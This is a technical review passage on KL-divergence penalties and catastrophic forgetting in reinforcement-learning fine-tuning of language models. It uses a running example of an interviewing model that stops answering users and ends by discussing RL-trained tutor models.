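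After 100 further steps, they measured the divergence in both directions. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately high. The new model mostly wrote solutions that the reference would also have written, but it had stopped producing others that the reference used. Both divergences came close to zero only at β = 1, because the model had hardly changed at that setting.

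Huang and colleagues blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. But their main runs used K3 in the loss, and according to Shah and colleagues' analysis, that does not give a reverse-KL gradient. A second set of runs used another estimator, half the square of the log ratio, which does give a reverse-KL gradient. These runs showed the same decline with weak penalties and the same standstill with a strong one. In both sets, the new model generated all the samples used to calculate the penalty, and this may matter as much as the direction of the KL.

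To remedy this, ARMOR samples four solutions to each problem from the reference policy and adds one correct solution to the group sampled from the current model. If none of the four is correct, training skips the problem. ARMOR adds only correct solutions because an incorrect one would have a negative advantage and push the model away from the reference. The extra sampling increases the compute needed to generate solutions by about a quarter.

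ARMOR also changes how far one update can raise a token's probability. DAPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 1.28 times what it was when the model sampled it. ARMOR applies this limit to a mixture of the current model and the reference, with 15/16 of the weight on the current model in the Qwen2.5 runs. A token that is much more probable in the reference than in the current model can then rise much faster. If one token opened every answer, and its probability was 0.9 in the reference but had fallen to 0.001 in the current model, the usual limit would be 0.00128 and ARMOR's would be about 0.018.

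The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint of ordinary training and after further training with ARMOR. The mathematics column shows the average over three competition tests. GPQA tests science, and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of subjects. QAE is a variant of DAPO that calculates advantages differently.

| Model and algorithm | Mathematics | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
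| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

The researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on the 2024 AIME, one of the three mathematics tests, so the scores on that test are somewhat inflated. The gains with DAPO also appear on tests not used in the selection. General scores fell slightly with QAE. QAE gives about 80% of samples an advantage of zero, so it often ignores the reference's solutions, and the forward KL was indeed larger than with DAPO.

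Adding the reference's solutions without the new limit kept training stable, but at lower accuracy. The new limit alone raised the peak on AIME from 37% to over 40%, but accuracy then fell again. ARMOR could also repair a model that had already declined, starting from step 200, though the result was not as good as when it started from the peak. Training the original model to imitate the best checkpoint on its own samples was stable too, but it improved average mathematics accuracy by at most 0.8 points over that checkpoint.

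A trainer could adapt the method to conversation by adding one of the old model's answers to each group of messages that follows a full reply. Even if the new model wrote only questions, the update would have an answer to compare them with. This would help only if the answer earned a higher reward than the questions. If asking still earned 0.1 more, the added answer would have a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. STaR-GATE avoids this problem because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of its sampled answers whatever the reward for asking.

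## Choosing the earlier model and the conversations to compare on

Every KL penalty compares the model in training with an earlier model on a set of conversations, and the trainer has to choose both. STaR-GATE compares each model with the one from the previous round, on finished interviews. A poor choice of either can let the model stop answering while the measured divergence stays small.

### Small steps that add up

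Suppose the penalty keeps each round's model within 0.05 nats of the previous round's, measured by the forward KL on the choice of act. The original model answers Zara's full reply with probability 0.90, and each round of training shifts the model towards asking questions until it reaches this limit.

| Round | Probability of answering | Forward KL from the previous round | Forward KL from the original |
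|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The five allowances of 0.05 nats sum to 0.25, but the last model's KL from the original is about 1.2 nats. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so five equal steps in the same direction produce about 25 times the KL of one step. If the 0.05 limit applied to the KL from the original model, the probability of answering could not fall below 0.78, however many rounds there were.

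The drift needs a steady push. If some rounds favoured answers and others questions, the steps would partly cancel.

A penalty subtracted from the reward behaves in a similar way. If asking has a reward advantage of Δ, and each round trains to the reverse-KL optimum before its model becomes the next reference, the odds of answering after n rounds are

9 × exp(−n × Δ / β)

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β / n. With Δ and β both at 0.1, the probability of answering after each of five rounds is 0.77, 0.55, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.06. A trainer who moves the reference four times has in effect cut the penalty to a fifth.

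### Fixed and moving references

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in RL training, recommends a fixed reference for this reason. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model moves further from the frozen reference and its scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Replacing the reference every 100 steps or so would lower the measured KL, but it would also do less to preserve the base model's abilities. The guide instead recommends strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. However, its suggested minimum β of 0.001 is far too weak to keep the model answering in the two-act example if asking gets 0.1 more reward than answering.

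The same drift occurs in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adds a penalty for drifting from the original pretrained model, but notes that a large penalty slows learning. It therefore weakens the penalty on low-reward samples, which need correcting, and strengthens it on high-reward ones, where the model might otherwise exploit faults in the reward.

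Slow learning is also the main argument for updating the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in a long RL run on a 1.5B reasoning model, the KL term came to dominate the loss, which shrank the updates. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the model let training continue to improve it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with a fixed reference in RLHF. One version kept the fixed reference but used a penalty coefficient of β / i in round i, which has the same optimum as the resets if every round converges. It did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty towards the original reference does not.

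These two results concern the task that the reward measures. A trainer who wants to keep a skill that the reward doesn't measure has less reason to update the reference model, since no later reference will be better at that skill than the original.

A third option is to use a moving average of the model's recent weights as the reference, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) does to improve GRPO and similar algorithms. This smooths the model's drift but does not limit how far it can drift in total. If the average moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update, the original weights make up less than 1% of the average after 1,000 updates.

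The KL over messages is the sum of a part for the act and a part for the wording, so a trainer could use a different reference model for each part. The original model would be the reference for how often the new model answers, and a recent model would be the reference for how it words the answers. None of these studies tried this, and it would be awkward in practice because the trainer would have to estimate the probability of answering by sampling messages and classifying them.

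### Restarting from the original weights

Andukuri and colleagues used the previous round's model as the reference but started each round of fine-tuning from the original weights. Restarting undoes any change that the new training data do not reproduce. For example, if the first round made the model worse at translation, the second would still start with the original model's translation ability.

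But the data includes the answers, so changes in them can pass from one round to the next. Suppose a model asks another question instead of answering after 5% of finished interviews. Those questions enter the next round's data as if they were answers, and a fresh copy of the original weights is trained on them.

There is some evidence that restarts work over a few rounds. In *I-SHEEP* (2024), a 72B model repeatedly generated and filtered its own training data. The best chat results came in the third round, from training the base model on that round's data alone. Training it on the larger set of data from all rounds combined gave lower scores.

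Over more rounds, the losses may outweigh the gains. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses a much simpler case, linear regression in which each new model learns only from the previous one's predictions. Each round removes some of the noise, which lowers random error, but also some of the signal, which raises systematic error. Total error therefore falls at first and then rises. Starting each model from the same weights would not prevent the loss of signal, because it happens through the predictions.

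STaR-GATE's questions are better protected from this than its answers. In every round, it uses gold responses from GPT-4 to choose which interviews to keep, but it doesn't check the answers that follow those interviews against anything outside the model. If the original model wrote a share of the answers in each round, that share would come from a model that doesn't change, but some of the improvement from round to round would be lost.

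### Staying near the best model so far

Huang and colleagues measured the penalty against their model's best checkpoint so that it would not pull the model back towards a weaker starting point. For this to work, the score used to choose the checkpoint must measure the skill that training could damage. Choosing among the questions-only Questioners by gold log probability, for example, would have favoured those worst at responding.

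Tying a model to a checkpoint that has already deteriorated could do harm, and *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a case of this. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve programming problems, rewarding a program only if it passed all the tests. Training ran in three 50-step stretches, which Lin calls campaigns, each starting where the last had ended. One version had no KL penalty, another had β = 0.05, and a third raised β from 0.01 to 0.02 and then 0.03. The table shows the share of sampled programs that passed at the start and end of each campaign.

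| Penalty | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 → 0.06 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.22 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.07 | 0.56 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.08 |
| β rising | 0.31 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.06 | 0.63 → 0.00 |

In between, every campaign peaked at 0.94 or higher. Lin concludes that the penalty made matters worse because it kept the model in each new campaign close to the degraded model from the previous one.

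This cannot explain the first campaign, which ended near zero with and without a penalty, because there was not yet a degraded model to stay close to. It also fits the later campaigns poorly, because the penalised models began them at 0.56 to 0.75, and models that had just collapsed would probably have started lower.

Much of this may be due to how Lin measured the scores. Each score comes from 16 attempts at a single randomly chosen problem, so it depends heavily on how hard that problem is. Among 50 such scores, the highest will probably be near 1 if some of the problems are easy. The last score could come from a hard problem, so there will often appear to be a fall from the highest score to the last even if the model has not changed.

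The same difficulty affects Lin's test of which checkpoint to restart from. In a separate 200-step run, the score rose to 0.81 around step 50 and later fell to near zero. Lin took checkpoints from this run and trained each for 20 more steps. The one from the peak ended at 0.81 and the one from step 150 at 0.00, but their average scores over the 20 steps were 0.27 and 0.24. A checkpoint from step 100, when performance was already falling, averaged 0.31. The final scores may depend more on the last problem drawn than on the checkpoint.

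The advantage also didn't clearly last when Lin chained ten campaigns of 20 steps. A control system that carried the peak checkpoint forward and sometimes shortened the next campaign ended at 13.8% on average, against 11.8% for ordinary training, with widely overlapping intervals. A simpler rule did better, at 22.2% over three runs. It also carried the peak checkpoint forward, but limited each campaign to about three steps more than the previous one took to peak. The gain could therefore come from training less, from the choice of checkpoint, or from both.

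Results on two sets of held-out problems conflict on whether ordinary training did any harm. After five campaigns, the 7B model solved 12% of one set, down from 25% before training. It solved 42% of the other, while a 32B model without this training solved 34%. Lin's experiments show that KL penalties of these strengths did not keep training stable, but they are weak evidence that a degraded reference caused the instability.

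### Turns that the penalty never measures

Even with a good reference, a penalty protects answers only if the trainer measures it where answers are due. For two models that talk to the same user, the KL over whole conversations is a sum over the model's turns:

KL(conversations) = Σ E[ KL(messages, given the history so far) ]

The user's replies drop out because their probabilities given the history are the same whichever model is talking to the user. The average, E, is over the histories that arise when the first model in the KL talks to the user, so a change in the model's behaviour after a full reply is weighted by how often full replies occur in those conversations.

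Suppose a new model's probability of answering after a finished interview has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01, a forward KL of 3.82 nats. If one in every 100 histories in the training sample is a finished interview, this drop adds only 0.038 nats to the average KL, less than the 0.05 allowed per round in the first example. If training cuts every conversation off before an answer is due, the sample contains no finished interviews, so the drop adds nothing to the average and increasing β makes no difference.

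Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, met a closely related problem and measured the KL penalty where the loss of ability occurred. They trained one model to play four roles, each with its own prompt. As the policy, it acts in tasks such as customer service or 20 Questions. As the critic, it predicts what will follow from an action and judges whether the action was good. In the third role, it revises the action using that criticism. In the fourth, it combines what actually happened next with a prediction of the rest to produce a training target for the critic.

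The training losses apply to acting and criticising. The model relies on prompts alone to revise actions and write the critic's targets, and it became steadily worse at following those two prompts. In every run, the training score eventually fell to zero.

Hong and colleagues then added a KL(current || initial) penalty for each of the two untrained skills, measured on the messages the model writes under that skill's prompt. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. But the extra training hardly improved final performance, so the researchers left the penalties out of their standard method and stopped training before the collapse. They give no figures for the comparison.

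The questions-only Questioner was in a similar position, since it had no training under the prompt for responding. Adding answers, as STaR-GATE does, in effect measures the penalty under that prompt. Hong and colleagues' model learned from its own revised actions, so its training score fell when it could no longer revise them, but the Questioner's training score kept rising despite the damage.

The result also suggests that a reverse-KL penalty can work if the trainer chooses the prompts. The current model writes the samples, but every prompt calls for the skill to be preserved, so training always covers it. This would be less reliable for a model whose samples were already nearly all questions.

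A penalty can also use text unrelated to the training task. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught models an invented verb, "blorked", in active sentences and tested whether they could use it in the passive. To protect the models' existing knowledge of English, they added a KL penalty at every update on 100 sentences drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The penalty compared the predictions of the model being trained with those of the earlier model at each token. Because it used existing sentences instead of sampled conversations, the model's behaviour in training could not remove any sentence from the comparison.

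This works for a general ability such as grammar, but an encyclopedia contains few finished interviews. Two models could make the same predictions about every sentence in Wikipedia and still respond completely differently to Zara's reply. A trainer could instead use the same method on a fixed set of finished interviews, each followed by the original model's answer.

Wilson and Frank also checked directly for forgetting by testing every model on 50 sentences with ordinary verbs. They discarded any model that scored below 75%, the standard they applied to their human participants. An equivalent test for a conversational model would be to give it 50 finished interviews held out of training and count how often it answers. This would catch a model that had collapsed into only asking questions, whatever its KL divergence.

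### Preparing the earlier model

All these methods depend on whoever carries out the later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change how the earlier model is trained, so that it loses less when someone else fine-tunes it. They maximise the reward of the worst later model within a given distance:

maximise over π: min E_Q[ reward ] − β × KL(π || reference)

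Here π is the earlier model, and the minimum is over all later models Q with KL(Q || π) no greater than a limit ρ. The worst such model has

Q(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(−reward(y) / λ)

where a smaller λ corresponds to a larger limit. This is the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it turns the first term of the objective into

−λ × ln E_π[ exp(−reward / λ) ]

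For large λ, this is close to the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ. Training therefore favours a model that does well consistently over one with the same average reward but more frequent failures.

The more consistently the earlier model answers after a full reply, the less later training can reduce its probability of answering. Suppose the reward at that point is 1 for an answer and 0 for a question, and later training can move the model by up to 0.05 nats. The probability of answering can then fall from 0.90 to 0.79, but only from 0.99 to 0.945.

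Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the method, FRPO, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and then fine-tuning it on 25,000 programming examples. Before the programming stage, the models trained with GRPO and with FRPO at λ = 2 both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5%, with almost equal programming scores of 62.5% and 62.4%. The other six values of λ gave mathematics scores between 44.5% and 63.1%, all higher than GRPO's, so the size of the benefit depends on λ. In other experiments, models trained with FRPO to refuse harmful requests also kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics.

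Nobody appears to have applied the method to asking and answering. A trainer could use it to make a model answer reliably after full replies before teaching it to ask better questions, but this would only weakly guarantee that the model kept answering, because the limit is an average over prompts. If finished interviews make up one prompt in 100, a model that answered 90% of them could stop answering altogether and add only 0.023 nats to the average, less than half of a limit of 0.05. Protecting that turn would require finished interviews to make up a much larger share of the prompts used to train the earlier model.

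## Whether distance from the old model predicts what is forgotten

A KL penalty protects answers only if the trainer measures it on finished interviews. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) reports that the KL between the old and new models on the new task alone predicts how much the new model forgets of everything else. If so, that would ease the requirement, because someone teaching a model to interview users could roughly predict the damage from the KL on the interviews, without testing any old skill.

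### Forgetting in language models and a digit classifier

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and RL, varying the learning rate and other settings. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT models learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

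Among models that had learned the new task about equally well, those trained with RL scored nearly as well as before on six older tests, which covered common sense, facts, instruction following and programming. The SFT models' scores fell, most steeply after training on mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with higher scores, but these fell in the same way when the models were trained on chemistry with SFT.

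Finding out what determines how much a model forgets took more training runs than were practical with a language model, so the researchers built a small network with the same problem. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network first learned both this task and how to recognise items of clothing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on digits only and tracked its accuracy on clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

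Equally accurate networks can be at very different distances from the old one. Suppose the old network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.19 and the odd digits 0.05 in total. Two fine-tuned networks both give the even digits a total probability of 0.98. One keeps them equally likely, and its forward KL from the old network is 0.016 nats. The other gives 0.90 to the digit 0 and 0.02 to each of the other four, and its forward KL is 1.46 nats, about 90 times as large.

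Forgetting followed a single curve when the researchers plotted it against this KL, whichever method or labels they had used. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. In the small network, reverse KL accounted for 93%, almost as much as forward KL, while measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved accounted for only 34–58%.

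The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data include checkpoints from the middle of training. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

An experiment with chosen labels gives better evidence. The researchers found the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the old network. This labelling keeps the correct digits in their old proportions and drops the incorrect ones. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, while SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network forgot about as much as RL. In this network, then, forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, and the choice between SFT and RL affected forgetting only by changing that distribution.

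### Why RL usually moves a model less

On-policy training starts from messages that the model already writes and changes how often it writes them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If it keeps only its correct answers, in their old proportions, the reverse KL from the old model is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. No policy that is always correct is closer to the old model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest always-correct policy the model can represent. Real networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so the theorem explains why RL tends to stay close to the old model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

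SFT moves the model towards whoever wrote the examples, whose outputs may be far from the model's own. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL strengthens every problem-solving strategy that works, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. How much the model forgets then depends on how well the writer of the examples matches it. In that study, Qwen3-32B wrote the SFT data. After training on it, Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which even beat the RL-trained models on a hard science test.

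Training on correct examples can cause forgetting by teaching an arbitrary preference among equally good outputs, as when every even digit is labelled 0. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier that outputs one token. Fitting the style of the new examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks, whereas the reward in RL does not favour one correct output over another.

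RL may cause less forgetting than SFT because it trains on the model's own messages, or because it also learns from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the messages mattered more. RL that ignored incorrect messages preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a model trained with a preference method on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

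Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and the average on other tests by 0.2. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to this advantage, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

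Their explanation is that RL is mode-seeking, which they illustrate with bell curves. The ideal distribution has one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. A learner with only one curve has to move it from the old position to the new, and it loses slightly more of the old position under reverse KL (0.70 of the overlap) than under forward KL (0.64). A learner that starts with two curves can move one and leave the other alone. It did this with almost no loss under reverse KL, but under forward KL it took probability from the old curve to cover the new position and lost 0.12. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new position was further away.

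### Two different reverse KLs

This need not contradict the finding that a reverse-KL penalty does little to stop a model abandoning answers, because the two results compare the new model with different models. The penalty is KL(new || old). Chen and colleagues' argument is about KL(new || ideal), where the ideal model is the optimum under that penalty. RL minimises this second KL when it maximises reward minus the penalty.

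A model's reverse KL from the ideal policy can differ widely from its reverse KL from the old model. In the earlier two-act example with β = 0.01, the ideal policy almost never answers. A model that matches it has a reverse KL of zero from the ideal policy and 2.30 nats from the old model. Mode-seeking training preserves answers only if the ideal policy still gives them.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make this condition explicit. In their analysis, RL keeps the old behaviour because its target includes a fixed share of that behaviour, while SFT trains only on new examples. The SFT learner in the bell-curve simulation also trains only on samples from the new curve. RL's advantage in these models therefore comes partly from what the target contains, not only from the direction of the KL.

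Chen and colleagues' RL also caused little forgetting without the penalty, when β is zero and the formula for the ideal policy no longer applies. But as β approaches zero, that policy approaches the old model restricted to rewarded outputs. RL should end up at the same place according to Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, so the two explanations differ mainly in emphasis.

### Where the prediction weakens

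Chen and colleagues also directly tested whether KL is linked to forgetting. They compared GRPO with SFT on the starting model's own correct responses and SFT on responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell shows the average number of points lost on other tests, then the forward KL from the starting model. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model and training task | SFT on own responses | SFT on the larger model's | GRPO |
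|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

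KL from the old model separates GRPO from SFT well, but it is little help in predicting which of two SFT runs will forget more. GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot least in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six rows. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, but this mixes tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of ten or more. Using the logarithm of KL and comparing results only within the same model and task gives a correlation of about 0.8, mostly because of the gap between GRPO and SFT.

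A study from February 2026 found a less consistent relationship. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents to give them new knowledge. One set contained invented news and the other biomedical texts. For each model and set, they correlated the KL on the training documents with the loss of two older skills:

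| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses only six points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none does. Fine-tuning on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less to predict. Llama's instruction-following score was 85.25% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning on them. These results don't confirm the claim outside the tasks where Shenfeld and colleagues tested it, but there are too few of them to refute it.

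The same study also tested ways to reduce the KL. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 almost completely preserved the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during training on the news. The score fell from 37.2% to 36.2% with the penalty and to 23.9% without it. The penalty hardly helped the 7B model, whose score fell from 49.9% to 27.6% with it and to 24.5% without it. Having the model rewrite the documents in its own words before training did not reliably help either.

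How much a model forgets also depends on the skill. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the largest losses in instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that had improved most when developers turned the pretrained models into assistants. Across seven tests, the correlation between that earlier improvement and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. We can't predict which skills will decline from a single KL figure for the new task.

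Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a similar limit in on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the model writes a response, and a copy of the model that has also seen a solution or feedback supplies target probabilities for every token. The method forgot more than GRPO even though its data are on-policy. Training on mathematics with self-distillation raised accuracy on the AIME exam from 32.7% to 56.4% and lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. After training with GRPO, the figures were 44.7% and 80.8%. GRPO also improved mathematics less, so this comparison alone doesn't show which method forgets more for the same gain.

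Training on four tasks in a row gave a clearer result. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category, while self-distillation's tool-use score had fallen to 9.9%, from 48.9% before any training. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an identity. For a given rate of success,

KL(taught || old) = KL(closest || old) + extra

Here "taught" is the policy that the informed copy trains the model towards, and "closest" is the policy nearest the old model with the same success rate. The extra term is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. A copy that has seen one particular solution will usually favour that solution's reasoning and format. On-policy data determine which outputs the model is trained on, but how far it moves depends on the copy's targets.

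Wang and colleagues also compared the drop in performance on each test with how similar the test was to the training task. Performance mostly improved on tasks that were very similar or very different, and dropped most on those in between. The researchers suggest that these intermediate tasks are similar enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit from it.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that an RL model kept more old skill than an SFT model despite a larger KL. But they measured the KL on the old tasks and started the RL run from the SFT model, so their result doesn't test whether KL on the training data predicts forgetting. Other work already assumes that it does. For example, *GFT* (2026) uses KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting.

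The difference between SFT and RL is also smaller in models that developers have released. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their predecessors, question by question. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 100 others has the same average score, so they counted losses and gains separately and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and SFT and RL had similar effects. However, the models differed in their data and starting points, so this was not a controlled comparison.

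Some of the losses were failures to answer in the required form. One group of programming models replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been through RL, appeared to have forgotten a lot in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model no longer produces when asked.

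### Applying the claim to the Questioner

The questions-only Questioner stopped answering even though it learned from questions that the original model had written, at least in the first round. Andukuri and colleagues sampled the conversations once and then ran SFT on them, as Chen and colleagues did in the version in which Llama 1B lost up to 34.6 points. The Questioner's failure may therefore not be a counterexample to the idea that training on a model's own messages protects it from forgetting.

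A fixed dataset of the model's own messages is on-policy only at the first update. If the messages are a fresh, unselected sample, the average gradient at that point is zero, because they already occur in proportion to their probability under the model. Any systematic change therefore comes from how the messages were selected. After a few updates the model has changed but the dataset has not, and SFT keeps raising the probability of the same messages. When Chen and colleagues generated new data from the current model at the start of each epoch, they found little or no forgetting. STaR-GATE restarts from the original weights, so its data are never updated to match the model being trained.

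Choosing the best of ten interviews does not require a large move either. Rank all the interviews the model might hold for a given user and request from 0 to 1. The best of ten has probability density 10u⁹ at rank u, where a single interview has density 1. The reverse KL between them is

ln 10 − 9/10 = 1.40 nats

for the whole interview. A model that learned exactly this selection would stay close to the original. SFT can go much further: on MMLU, Llama 1B ended 39.3 nats from its starting point after SFT on its own responses and 4.1 after GRPO. The claim in *RL's Razor* could therefore accommodate the Questioner's failure if the model had moved a long way on the interviews, but nobody appears to have measured this.

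The full method is a harder case for the claim. In the first round, it was meant to differ from the questions-only version only in the added answers. If both versions moved about equally far from the old model on the interview questions, the KL there could not explain why only one of them stopped answering. Measuring the KL after the interview as well would reveal the difference, but this would test the old skill directly, which the claim was supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, training on the added answers may have kept the questions closer to the old model's, since the same weights produce both. Computing the KL on the interview questions for each version would show whether they moved equally far.

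There are two reasons to expect answering to suffer more than a general prediction would suggest. First, the text before the model's turn is almost the same after Zara's last reply as it is midway through her interview, but the model should now answer instead of asking another question. This resembles the partly similar tasks on which Wang and colleagues saw the largest losses. Second, models learn to answer requests mainly in post-training, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that skills learned at that stage were the most fragile.

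A result from Chen and colleagues suggests that a different training method might have prevented the failure. They tested chat ability by comparing models' replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of comparisons before training on Countdown, 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after RL. Both trained models had practised only Countdown's arithmetic puzzles, so a lack of ordinary replies in training was not enough to destroy the ability to give them. An on-policy Questioner, updated on fresh interviews after every batch, might likewise keep answering without any added answers. The evidence is indirect, because a number puzzle looks much less like a request for advice than an interview does. A reward that favoured asking after a full reply could also still remove the answers.

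## Tutors trained to guide with questions, and their own problem-solving

Tutoring resembles Zara's interview more closely than a number puzzle does. A good tutor asks questions over several turns and holds back the solution so the student can work it out. Several groups have trained language models to do this and then tested whether the models could still solve problems themselves.

A student who asks such a tutor for the answer should get a question back, but the same reply would score zero in a mathematics test. A fall in the test score can therefore have two causes:

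accuracy = P(gives an answer) × P(correct | gives an answer)

A tutoring model scores lower on a test if it still withholds answers or if it has become worse at mathematics. The published scores combine these two effects.

A model's problem-solving score can fall sharply in a tutoring conversation, even if the model was never trained as a tutor. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school word problems, first alone and then in conversation with a student who had made a mistake. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached the correct final answer 91% of the time alone and 19% in conversation, while GPT-4o-mini scored 90% and 84%. The problems in the second test may have been harder, and the student's error may have misled Llama. Llama may also have replied to the student instead of solving the problem.

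### A reward for teaching

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a tutor, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. The training set had 10,000 problems that the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time without help. They instructed the tutor in its prompt never to reveal the answer.

The tutor held eight conversations about each problem, of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student wrote eight solutions with the conversation still in view. The reward was

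reward = share of correct solutions − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the teaching, otherwise 0)

The judge, a larger Qwen model, checked each conversation twice for whether the tutor gave away the solution and twice for the tutor's manner, such as whether it talked too much. A single rejection triggered the penalty λ.

Suppose that telling the student the answer leads to eight correct solutions out of eight, and patient guidance leads to four. If λ is the penalty for telling, the tutor's reward is 1 − λ for telling and 0.5 for guiding, so guiding gets the higher reward only if λ is above 0.5. The trained tutors behaved roughly like this. With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of test conversations. With λ = 0.75, it did so in 10.6%, but the student's improvement also shrank from 36.2 percentage points to 25.3.

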